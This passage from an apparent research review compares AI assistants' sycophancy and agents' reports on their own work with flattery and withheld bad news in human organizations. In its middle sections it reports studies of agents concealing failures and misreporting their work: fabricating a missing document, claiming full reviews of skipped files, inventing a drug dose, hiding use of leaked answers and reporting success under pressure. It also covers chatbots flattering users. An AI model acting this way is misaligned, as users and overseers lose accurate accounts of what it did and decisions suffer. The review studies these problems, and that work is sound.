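| Claude 3 Haiku | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 40% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 2% | 18% |

The older model in each pair agreed slightly more when the user added "right?", and the newer one agreed less. Parikh found the same general trend in five of six model families, though some models went against it. But the newer models in the table all agreed more when the user added "maybe?". If developers trained their models to resist questions like "right?", a test using those questions would suggest that the problem was solved, even though the models still accommodated hesitant users. The trend also depends on the wording of the neutral question. When Parikh used "Should I go with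 Luna?", both older and newer models resisted "right?".

Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Parikh's results alone would suggest the opposite. Sonnet 5 agreed with 76% of the questions ending in "right?", while Sonnet 4.6 agreed with about 0% and almost never said that either option was better. Sonnet 5 also said yes to 84% of the neutral questions, and since Parikh asked about both options, it must often have called each one better than the other. Anthropic may still be right about the cases that matter, because refusing to help name a cat doesn't show that a model is less sycophantic on important questions.

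By 2025, leading models had become far less sycophantic than older ones on questions of fact. It is less clear whether they have improved further since, because the *PARROT* tests included no later models and Anthropic's statement covers only its own. For personal advice, the evidence is too mixed to show a decline. Researchers could make a good start by testing the newest models on Cheng and colleagues' advice requests and publishing the rates of both explicit criticism and endorsement.

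### A fair comparison

The evidence supports only a fairly narrow comparison between people and assistants. The models of 2025 had a higher ratio of approval to criticism of users' actions than popular Reddit commenters did. This doesn't show that assistants flatter users more than employees flatter their bosses, because the leading benchmarks compare models with strangers, with one another or with their own answers to a neutral question, while the surveys of employees cover silence on the job. GPT-5's 4% and the aircrew's 50% come from such different situations that comparing them would be meaningless.

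An experiment could settle the question by giving employees and assistants the same plans to review. Researchers would recruit managers from many companies, since bosses differ, and prepare business plans similar to the ones those managers write. Half of the plans would be sound, and half would contain a serious flaw that experts had agreed on beforehand, such as loan repayments that start before any of the new shops earn money. Without the sound plans, a reviewer who criticized everything would appear frank.

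Some employees would review a plan, believing that their own manager had written it and would read their comments. Others would review the same plan anonymously, for an experienced manager at another company. Assistants would get the plan either from a user who says she wrote it or from a user who says that an experienced manager elsewhere did. Every reviewer would get the same description of the author's experience, so the author's judgement would be equally good evidence in both cases, and only the reviewer's relationship with the author would change.

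People who didn't know the study's purpose would check whether each review mentioned the flaw, whether it recommended going ahead, and whether it gave the plan undeserved praise. Where possible, they would work from a plain list of each review's points, because an assistant's style might reveal that it wrote the review. The managers could also rate how ingratiating each review seemed. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* describes a questionnaire that could be adapted for this. It was based on ingratiation in organizations and asked students about AI tutors.

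The main result would be how much less frank each reviewer became when the plan's author asked for the review. Suppose employees mentioned the loan problem in 80% of anonymous reviews but 45% of reviews for their own managers, while an assistant mentioned it in 90% of reviews of someone else's plan and 75% of reviews of the user's. The rate would have fallen by 35 percentage points for the employees and 15 for the assistant, so the employees would be withholding more of what they had noticed. The assistant would also be the more useful reviewer. If the assistant had instead mentioned the problem in 40% of reviews regardless of who wrote the plan, it would be less useful than the employees but not sycophantic, because it would be bad at spotting problems with loans.

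The hardest part would be making the risk feel real to employees. People who know they are in a study may be braver than usual, and those who think only the researchers will see their comments have no reason to be afraid. Companies could ask staff to agree months in advance to occasional tests, then slip the plans into their ordinary work. The researchers would have to intercept the reviews before any manager could hold one against its author.

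## Do assistants hold back bad news about their own work?

An assistant that comments on a business plan usually knows no more about the plan than the person who pasted it in, so it can flatter that person but has little news of its own to hold back. An agent is an assistant that carries out a long task by itself, opening files, running programs and searching the web, and then reports what it did, so it may have bad news about its own work. If the bakery owner asks an agent to search three years of supplier invoices for overcharges, some files may fail to open. The agent's log will contain the error messages, but she will probably read only the final report, because checking every step would take about as long as doing the job herself. A manager who relies on a project team's weekly report is in much the same position, so agents' reports offer the closest counterpart to upward filtering.

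Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took this comparison directly from research on subordinates who hide failures from superiors. They judge each task once from the full record of what the agent did and once from its final report alone. If the report indicates success but the record shows failure, they call it upward deception. This definition also covers honest mistakes, although "deception" implies intent.

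### When a file won't open

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks and blocked the obvious way of doing each one. In some tasks, the model had to answer a question from an attached file, but the tools for reading it were broken. On average, models answered without disclosing the problem 62.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model.

In other tasks, the agent was asked to download a document that didn't exist and then use it. On average, in 45% of these tasks, the agent wrote a document itself, saved it and passed it off as the real one. This figure excludes cases where the agent gave any hint that the file was a placeholder.

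Many of the questions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the worst-performing models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A status form that offers only red, amber and green creates a similar problem for a project manager whose honest answer is "we haven't been able to test it".

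### When the job is merely long

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which nothing was broken. The researchers asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's security or check a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in, and the researchers told the model to explain what its review had covered. They counted a file as opened if the model had seen even one line of it that appeared nowhere else.

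Agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. Skipping a file isn't dishonest if the agent mentions it, but most didn't. The table shows what several of the models reported after an incomplete review.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
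| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

(The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.)

Grok-4.6 left the reader uninformed after 76% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5, because it usually did not mention the gap. A test that counted only false statements would still make Grok-4.6 look the most honest of these models.

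Like the aircrew survey, these figures cover only occasions when there was something to disclose, but they don't describe ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

The files also contained planted defects. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of them, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, so their reviews were worse, but a reader would have known not to rely on them.

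### Reports from ordinary work

The best estimate for everyday use comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents gave to software developers and compared each claim with the record of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

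The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Only 4% of the claims misstated whether an action had happened, when it happened or what it changed. In 69%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after making real changes and passing real tests.

Developers catch some of these errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of these episodes, 23% involved inaccurate reports. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so false reports may not have become more common. The study also can't count false reports that developers believed.

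Honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent's work sound worse than it was. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built or improved other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine had claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but the errors were in the same direction as those in human project reports, which are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

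### Three ways to arrive at the same report

In a hypothetical case, three agents each tell the bakery owner, "I went through the invoices and found no overcharges." The first opened a damaged file and didn't notice that half its pages were blank. The second saw an error message for the same file and left it out of the report. The third never opened the invoices, as its log shows. The owner can't tell these reports apart, and researchers often can't either.

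It is hard to tell from conversations alone why an assistant misreported its work. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate reports they found. Yang and colleagues could compare an agent's claims with the record of its work, which shows what evidence the agent had but not whether it noticed that evidence. In many of their cases, the agent seems to have missed the problem. One agent, which had to restore missing indexes in a database, passed two relevant tests and announced "All tasks complete," but its code skipped the repair under a condition that the tests hadn't covered.

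Smyth and colleagues know which files each agent opened, so they can distinguish an agent that didn't mention a gap in its review from one that falsely denied the gap. But they can't tell whether an agent that claimed a full review had lost track of what it had read.

Some of Guo and colleagues' logs are harder to excuse. One agent was looking for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, in a file it couldn't read. Its search returned "Dose found: None", but it then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The failure was plain in the search result, so the agent had good grounds to think its answer was unsupported.

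For the June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to summarize records of coding work that contained clear signs of trouble, such as failing tests. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. That rate is probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose records in which another model had misled the user. A model could also have overlooked the failing tests, and Anthropic concedes that there is "no bright line" between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

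A follow-up question can bring out information that an assistant left out. In another of Anthropic's tests, models solving a problem could come across leaked answers. Even when instructed to report such leaks, Mythos 5 failed to mention them in about a quarter of the episodes where it had seen one. When asked directly, Claude models disclosed it in the vast majority of cases. This suggests that they had omitted the information rather than missed it, although the question may have prompted them to look back at something they had passed over. Describing the use of leaks as "cheating" made all the models less likely to mention it in their final explanations. Employees who fear blame also hold back information, but the test doesn't show why the models did.

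Anthropic has also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that translates it into short descriptions. When someone asked Mythos 5 about an image that was missing, it described the image in detail, while the tool's output repeatedly described the model as fabricating. In another case, Mythos 5 was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It ran one query, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. The tool's output suggested that the model was acting as if it was close to its limit on text, although it had 2.43 million tokens (fragments of text) left. If that reading is right, the model stopped because it was mistaken about how much text it had left, and then stated a conclusion that its one query didn't support. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions, so these readings are only tentative evidence.

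Under pressure, an agent can recognise a failure in its work and still misreport it. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a cybersecurity case in which an agent correctly identified that it couldn't reach a system and that a required check was incomplete. Its instructions urged it to report success anyway, and the researchers classified its response as clear deception. The case doesn't show how often an agent would misreport a failure without being pushed.

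All three causes probably occur, and the Xarelto case is good evidence that failure to notice can't explain every case. Nobody has measured how common each cause is in ordinary work.

### "Done"

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a software project. The pull request came from a contributor's own copy of the project, so the agent had to add the new changes to that copy.

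The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed.

The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent uploaded to a different branch name, which didn't help either. It eventually found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project, sent the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

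Suppose a contractor is building an online shop for the bakery. He reports every week that the project is on track because the pages load and his test orders go through. But nobody has connected the site to the bank's real payment system, so customers can't pay on launch day. Like the 225 tests, his test orders were real evidence, but they didn't check what mattered. Someone had to try a real payment to find the problem, just as someone had to look at the pull request.

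The contractor had more chances than the agent to learn the truth. If he discovered the payment problem in the third week and still marked the fourth week green, he was no longer just mistaken but hiding the problem, perhaps because he feared losing the contract. The agent gave its report without checking the pull request, and nothing in the published account suggests that it knew the upload had gone astray. It investigated as soon as the developer objected, whereas a contractor might have argued, but the developer had to find the problem first. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a disputed claim typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time.

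### Better reports, and some worse ones

Agents often report accurately, as they did in most of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled. In Anthropic's summary test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 left out failures far less often than earlier Claude models, though Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also asked both models to analyse data that had a flaw or that existing code mishandled, and both noticed every problem. In one case, two of 42 people had no recorded age, and the code counted them as aged zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and explained the change to the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and warned the user that they pulled the figures down, but it called them a "convention", which made the problem sound more like a choice than a mistake.

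Newer models aren't always more candid. When Anthropic asked models to use tools they didn't have, such as a program for running code, Opus 4.8 avoided inventing a result 95% of the time and the newer Mythos 5 did so 87% of the time. When the request referred to something missing, such as an attachment, the figures were 91% and 82%. Mythos 5 tends to attempt an answer where Opus 4.8 would decline, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but that finding was about how models respond when told to assert falsehoods, not how they report on their own work.

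Training a model to admit failure in one situation may not make it do so in others. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document it had to download didn't exist, but failed to do so 72.5% of the time when the download tool was missing and the document might exist. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader after 94% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were possible to finish, so a model that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks might not have recognised the situation as similar.

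Telling an agent to be candid helps, at least with broken tools and unsuitable files. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, undisclosed failures fell from 64% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2.

### Do chains of agents lose bad news?

Many agents now divide a task among subagents. The subagents report to a main agent, which reports to the user. This adds a layer of management, and a subagent's warning could fail to reach the user.

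Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, six Claude and GPT models more often opened every file. But when reviews were still incomplete, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often than without subagents, and the GPT models continued to do so close to 100% of the time.

That doesn't mean delegation misled users more often overall. For example, if 70 of 100 reviews were incomplete and 80% of those were misleading, the user would get 56 misleading reports. If delegation reduced the incomplete reviews to 50 and 90% of those were misleading, the user would get 45. The experiment also doesn't show where the bad news was lost. A subagent may have skipped a file without telling the main agent, or the main agent may have left out a subagent's warning. Smyth and colleagues point to a third possibility by quoting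 Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Other researchers have studied how agents lose information in general. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* proves what must happen if every message in a chain is imperfect and nobody adds new evidence. The proof in that 2026 paper starts with a signal that leans toward the right answer by some amount μ₀. If each step preserves a fraction γ of it, then after L steps the remaining signal is

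γᴸ × μ₀

If each step preserves 90% of the signal, 73% remains after three steps and 35% after ten. An agent in the middle can help only by adding evidence, for example by opening the files itself. Likewise, a middle manager can help by visiting the shop floor instead of condensing other people's reports.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on passing along rules that an agent had worked out for itself, and all six lost information in the handover. Even a complete message may not be enough, because *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that agents sometimes received all the information they needed but failed to use it. Similarly, OpenAI's managers heard their testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025 but gave those doubts too little weight.

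None of these studies tests whether bad news disappears faster than good news, which would distinguish upward filtering from ordinary forgetting. A researcher could give an agent the results of ten passed checks and ten failed ones, equally important and equally easy to describe, and have it report through three more agents in turn. If six of each remained in the final report, that would suggest ordinary forgetting, but if eight passes and three failures remained, the chain would be losing more bad news than good, as layers of managers do.

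## What does being flattered do to a person's decisions?

Flattery can spoil a decision by making people too sure of their own judgement or by taking the place of facts that would have changed their minds. If everyone tells the bakery owner that her four shops are a brilliant idea, she may stop checking the plan, and she may also never learn about the loan. The difference matters because telling her about the loan won't help much if she is already certain she'll find the money somehow.

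### Seventy compliments a year

The best evidence on flattered bosses comes from a study by Park and colleagues. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. The final sample was the 451 who stayed in the job for at least three more years and whose outside directors also answered questions. Another 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with these executives filled in their own questionnaires.

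By their own count, these colleagues had each exaggerated a compliment about the executive's strategic insight an average of 3.64 times over the past year, and had overstated their agreement with the executive's view on strategy 3.31 times. A chief executive with 20 such colleagues would hear about 73 inflated compliments a year, or more than one a week. The true figure could be higher, because people may undercount behaviour they aren't proud of. Executives with high social standing, such as those with seats on several boards, received the most flattery, especially from people with less standing.

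To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked each executive to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Colleagues rated the executive on the same scale. The gap between the two ratings tended to be larger for executives who received more flattery.

The researchers then used company accounts to measure how much each firm changed its strategy over the next two years, including its spending on advertising, research and equipment, its overheads and debt, and the range of markets it sold in. Chief executives usually change strategy when their company falls behind its competitors, but those whose confidence had grown with the flattery changed less. Their companies tended to keep performing poorly, and boards were then more likely to dismiss these executives.

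Park and colleagues suggest that an overconfident executive blames poor results on the economy or on the people carrying out the plan, and so sees no reason to change the plan. If the bakery owner's first new shop lost money, she might blame the weather or the shop's manager and open the second on schedule.

At companies that were performing badly, receiving one standard deviation more flattery raised an executive's chance of dismissal by an estimated 64%. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average executive and one who receives more flattery than five out of six others. For example, if 10 in 100 executives would otherwise have been dismissed, the extra flattery would raise that to about 16.

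The dismissal result is surprisingly large given the modest links in the chain leading to it, so its direction is easier to trust than its size. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match, so differences in flattery are associated with only about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. The correlation between flattery and strategic change was −0.29.

### They still heard the bad news

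An obvious explanation is that the flatterers were also hiding problems. Park et al. checked this by asking the executives how often their colleagues had given them negative information about the company's results, competitors, and industry, how staff were carrying out its strategy, and what investors and others thought of its leadership. The colleagues answered matching questions, and their answers agreed well with the executives'.

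Executives who received more flattery didn't receive less negative information or more positive information, and the link between flattery and sticking to a failing strategy remained when the researchers took both into account. In these data, flattery seems to have worked by raising executives' confidence rather than by keeping them from hearing that things were going badly.

This result is important, but it doesn't show that flatterers are honest about problems, because the researchers counted how many pieces of bad news colleagues delivered, not the share they held back. An executive who hears 10 of 12 warnings would get the same score as one who hears 10 of 30. A softened warning would also count as much as a blunt one.

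The flatterers were also mainly outside directors and managers at other companies, not subordinates. They might want the executive to recommend them for a board seat, but they had no failing department to cover up, whereas the bakery's finance manager may have a reason both to flatter and to cover up a failing department.

The study's publicity blurred this point. *Warning to CEOs*, Boyer's announcement from Northwestern University's business school, describes subordinates praising their boss. In it, Ithai Stern, one of the researchers, advises chief executives to consult people who don't depend on them for a job. That advice is sensible but insufficient, because most of the flatterers in the study already met that condition. The owner would do better to ask someone who wants nothing from her. Executives in the study also changed strategy more if they had sought advice from people who weren't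 their friends, or whose professional background differed from their own.

### What a survey can show

Park and colleagues observed flattery but didn't control who received it. Flattered executives may therefore have differed from the others in some way that also made them slow to change. Arrogant people, for example, might attract flatterers and also dislike admitting mistakes.

The results held when the researchers allowed for a measure of narcissism, earlier company performance and how much flattery the executive had received before. They also held among the 313 executives whose earlier overconfidence was on record. Colleagues privately rated the flattered executives no lower than the others, so flattery wasn't just a sign of a weak leader. The changes in strategy came after the flattery, so they can't have caused it.

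Statistical controls account only for factors that researchers have measured, though. A talent for arguing might by itself lead an executive to win more agreement, feel more confident and defend a failing plan for longer. It is also less certain that the flattery came before the confidence, since the survey asked about the past year's flattery and the executive's present confidence at about the same time. The study makes a good case that flattery harms executives' decisions, but only an experiment could rule out explanations like these, and few companies would allow one.

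### A quarrel discussed with a chatbot

Researchers can easily make a chatbot flatter some people and not others. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in the same paper as their comparison of assistants with Reddit users.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with one of two versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved of those actions. Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (about 5.2 against 4.2). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (about 4.4 against 4.9). Yet they trusted their chatbot more than the other group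 did, by a little over 0.4 points for both its competence and its integrity, and were more inclined to use it again.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute posted on a Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the writer, and then read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points for being in the right and 1.45 and 1.03 for repair, probably because it is easier to change people's minds about an imaginary quarrel than about their own. Whether the reply was warm and human or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on either judgement, so a formal assistant that takes the user's side may be just as persuasive as a warm one.

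The researchers also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those given the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the flattering advice. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although it is easier to apologise in a letter written for a study than face to face.

The sycophantic replies may have done more than raise people's confidence, because they were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Unlike the chief executives, these users got praise and missed a relevant consideration at the same time, and the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

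A bigger weakness is that the study compared flattery with disapproval. The one-point difference could have come from flattery making people more self-righteous, if they would have scored 4.2 without any chatbot, or from criticism humbling them, if they would have scored 5.2. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that talked to no chatbot would have shown which explanation was right.

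Nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues explain in the earlier version of the paper that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Being less willing to apologise is a mistake only if an apology is due, and some participants may have deserved the reassurance they received.

### What an ordinary chatbot does

In an experiment that Hall and Hart published in October 2026, 438 people each chose a relationship problem and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. These details come from *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on their work.

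People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The ordinary chatbot's effects were close to those of the validating one, which makes it harder to dismiss the experiments of Cheng and colleagues as tests of an unusually flattering chatbot.

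However, Hall and Hart didn't measure what people decided. Someone who writes a long reply to a challenging chatbot may be thinking harder, or may just be arguing back. All of the evidence came from a single conversation about one kind of problem.

Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for counselling or mental health. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show whether the AI had flattered them or whether they chose badly.

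### Examples chosen to fit

An assistant can also mislead people without complimenting them, by selecting which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them and say how sure they were. A chatbot then offered another sequence that fitted the rule, and the person could guess again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers be even, but a narrower guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two", is tempting.

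Among people whose chatbot gave random examples of the rule, 29.5% discovered it. Only 5.9% did with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-5.1, which was not statistically different from the 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm each person's guess. On a 100-point scale, people's confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random examples, which often showed them that their guess was wrong.

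A perfectly logical person could fall into this trap. Suppose the sequences use even numbers up to 100. There are 125,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, but only 48 in which each number is two more than the last. If someone sees 8, 10, 12 and believes it is a random example, it is about 2,600 times more likely under the narrow rule than under the broad one:

(1/48) / (1/125,000) ≈ 2,604

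Even a person who had given the narrow rule a 1% chance should now give it about 96%. But if the chatbot picked 8, 10, 12 because the person had just guessed "up by two", it would have picked something similar under either rule, so the example is not evidence for either one. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of logical people in this position would learn nothing on average, while each person became more certain of a guess. Likewise, if the owner tells an assistant that fast expansion works and it replies with five bakeries that expanded fast and did well, she learns very little about her own chances.

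Enthusiasm seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions about examples, 11.8% of people found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The puzzle is abstract, though, and people in the random group were more likely to leave before the end, which may have affected that group's results. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot. People tend to test examples that fit their first guess anyway, so the ordinary chatbot may not have made them worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone.

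### Compared with no advice at all

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who received no advice, and their result is the strongest evidence against the usual fears about how sycophancy affects decisions. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that economists use to study decisions. Several resembled business or financial choices, such as dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, deciding how much stock to produce when demand is uncertain, and forecasting a company's earnings. Most of the tasks involved real money, usually a few dollars. In one task, people judged how much society should pay to cure a disease, but nobody had to choose a medical treatment.

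For each task, people first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first discussed the decision for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If this had pushed people further towards their initial leaning, the cautious and bold investors who talked to the chatbot would have ended up further apart than those who didn't.

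They ended up closer together, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across the tasks. The gap narrowed noticeably in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in only one. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82% expected the opposite.

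There is no correct amount to give to a stranger or to put into shares, so choices that move closer together aren't always better. In the tasks that did have right answers, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident, and at least in those tasks their improved accuracy gave them some reason to be.

This is probably because even a biased adviser can be informative. More than a third of the chatbot's arguments went against the user, and the two sides moved closer together when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the ordinary chatbot gave people little that could have changed their minds.

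We can't learn much from these results about a decision like the bakery owner's. The participants did unfamiliar exercises for small sums, and hardly anyone has much pride invested in a stock-ordering puzzle. The owner has spent months on her plan and has probably told her family about it. Cheng and colleagues asked about people's own conduct, where flattery may be harder to resist, so both experiments' results could be correct. But the experiments differ in their comparison groups as well as their topics, so nobody can yet say which difference matters.

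### Do people see through it?

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect an assistant to tilt its advice towards what they already favour, and correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious investors would put 30% of their money in shares without advice, and bold ones 70%. The assistant's honest advice to everyone would be 50%, but it shifts this ten points towards each user's leaning, so cautious investors hear 40% and bold ones hear 60%. If both groups know about the shift and correct for it, they all choose 50%. If the assistant starts shifting its advice by 20 points and people still correct for only ten, they choose 40% and 60%. The two groups are still closer together than they would have been without advice, but each is ten points away from the honest recommendation.

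That fits what happened in the experiment. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than those who used it less often, as expected if experience teaches people to make the correction. However, frequent users may differ in other ways, and the researchers only inferred the correction from people's choices.

Distrusting an AI doesn't seem to protect people from its flattery. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. People who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but flattery changed their judgement of the dispute about as much as it changed the others'. People who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only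 repeated their own view.

People are similarly poor at discounting flattery from colleagues. According to research that Park and colleagues review, people readily recognise flattery aimed at others but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. When they hear a compliment, they tend to search their memories for evidence that it is true. They question it even less if they have already heard it from someone else, so a chief executive who hears the same praise from 20 people is less likely to doubt it. A compliment can also have some effect on someone who suspects it is insincere.

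At poorly performing companies, more sophisticated flattery had a stronger link with sticking to the old strategy. A skilled flatterer may present a compliment as a request for advice, or begin by mentioning a club or political party that they and the executive both belong to. One manager told the researchers that he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The whole industry had been recovering at the time, which might have explained the turnaround, "but I didn't mention that," he said. Nothing he told the executive was false, which made the flattery hard to detect. GPT-4o's praise for a joke business in April 2025 was much easier to spot as flattery.

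People have good reason to discount a subordinate's praise more than a machine's. The owner, for example, knows that her finance manager wants to keep his job. But neither study tested whether bosses correct for flattery from people who report to them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the supposed human adviser was a stranger with nothing to gain, and most of the executives' flatterers were their peers.

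### Six years or four minutes

The studies of executives and chatbot users have opposite strengths, as the table shows.

| Study | Flattery compared with | Random assignment | Final outcome | Time from flattery to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Less flattery | No | Company performance and dismissal | Several years |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | A disapproving chatbot | Yes | Stated willingness to repair the conflict | Minutes |
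| Batista and Griffiths | Random or contrary examples | Yes | Solving a puzzle | Minutes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No conversation | Yes | Choices, often for small sums | Minutes |

The research on executives followed decisions that affected whole companies for long enough to see the results. The chatbot experiments give much better evidence of cause and effect than that research does, but only for small decisions that people made almost immediately. The effect of three minutes of flattery might wear off by the next day, or it might build up if someone consults the same assistant every evening for a year, as the effect of repeated compliments seems to do for executives.

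A 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues provides the nearest AI counterpart to the executives' inflated opinion of themselves. Batista and Griffiths report that after brief conversations with agreeable chatbots in the experiment, people held more extreme attitudes and rated themselves as more intelligent and "better than average". Conlon and Schwardmann note that the conversations concerned four highly polarized political issues, and that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes. Research on AI has not yet shown that a higher opinion of oneself leads to worse decisions, a link that Park and colleagues traced among executives.

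The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the agreeable chatbot to the disapproving one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like an assistant to be on their side but lose patience when it has nothing to add. If so, an assistant that flatters moderately may do more harm than one that flatters excessively, because people will keep using it.

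Flattery can damage a boss's standing with others even if it never affects her business decisions. *Too Naïve to Lead* reports 13 studies with 4,612 participants on how people judge leaders who do favours for flatterers. Observers often concluded that such leaders had naively fallen for the flattery. This impression affected how competent and warm the leaders seemed, how committed people felt to them and how fair the organization appeared. If the bakery owner promoted her finance manager after months of compliments, the rest of her staff would probably notice. They would be much less likely to know if she opened the fourth shop because an AI assistant told her it was a wonderful idea.

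## What happens when bad news does not reach the people who decide?

The flattered chief executives seem to have heard as much bad news as anyone else, but changed course less in response. When subordinates withhold or soften bad news, even a modest boss can make a terrible decision because she doesn't have the facts. Two well-documented cases are NASA's last flight of the space shuttle Columbia and Nokia's loss of the smartphone market.

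### Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch, and managers knew about it that afternoon. The official investigators' day-by-day account, republished as Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, shows how the two groups' levels of concern then diverged. The film analysts had never seen such a large piece of foam hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. They had no clear picture of the impact, so they asked for military images of the wing in orbit. Engineers assessing the damage made two more requests.

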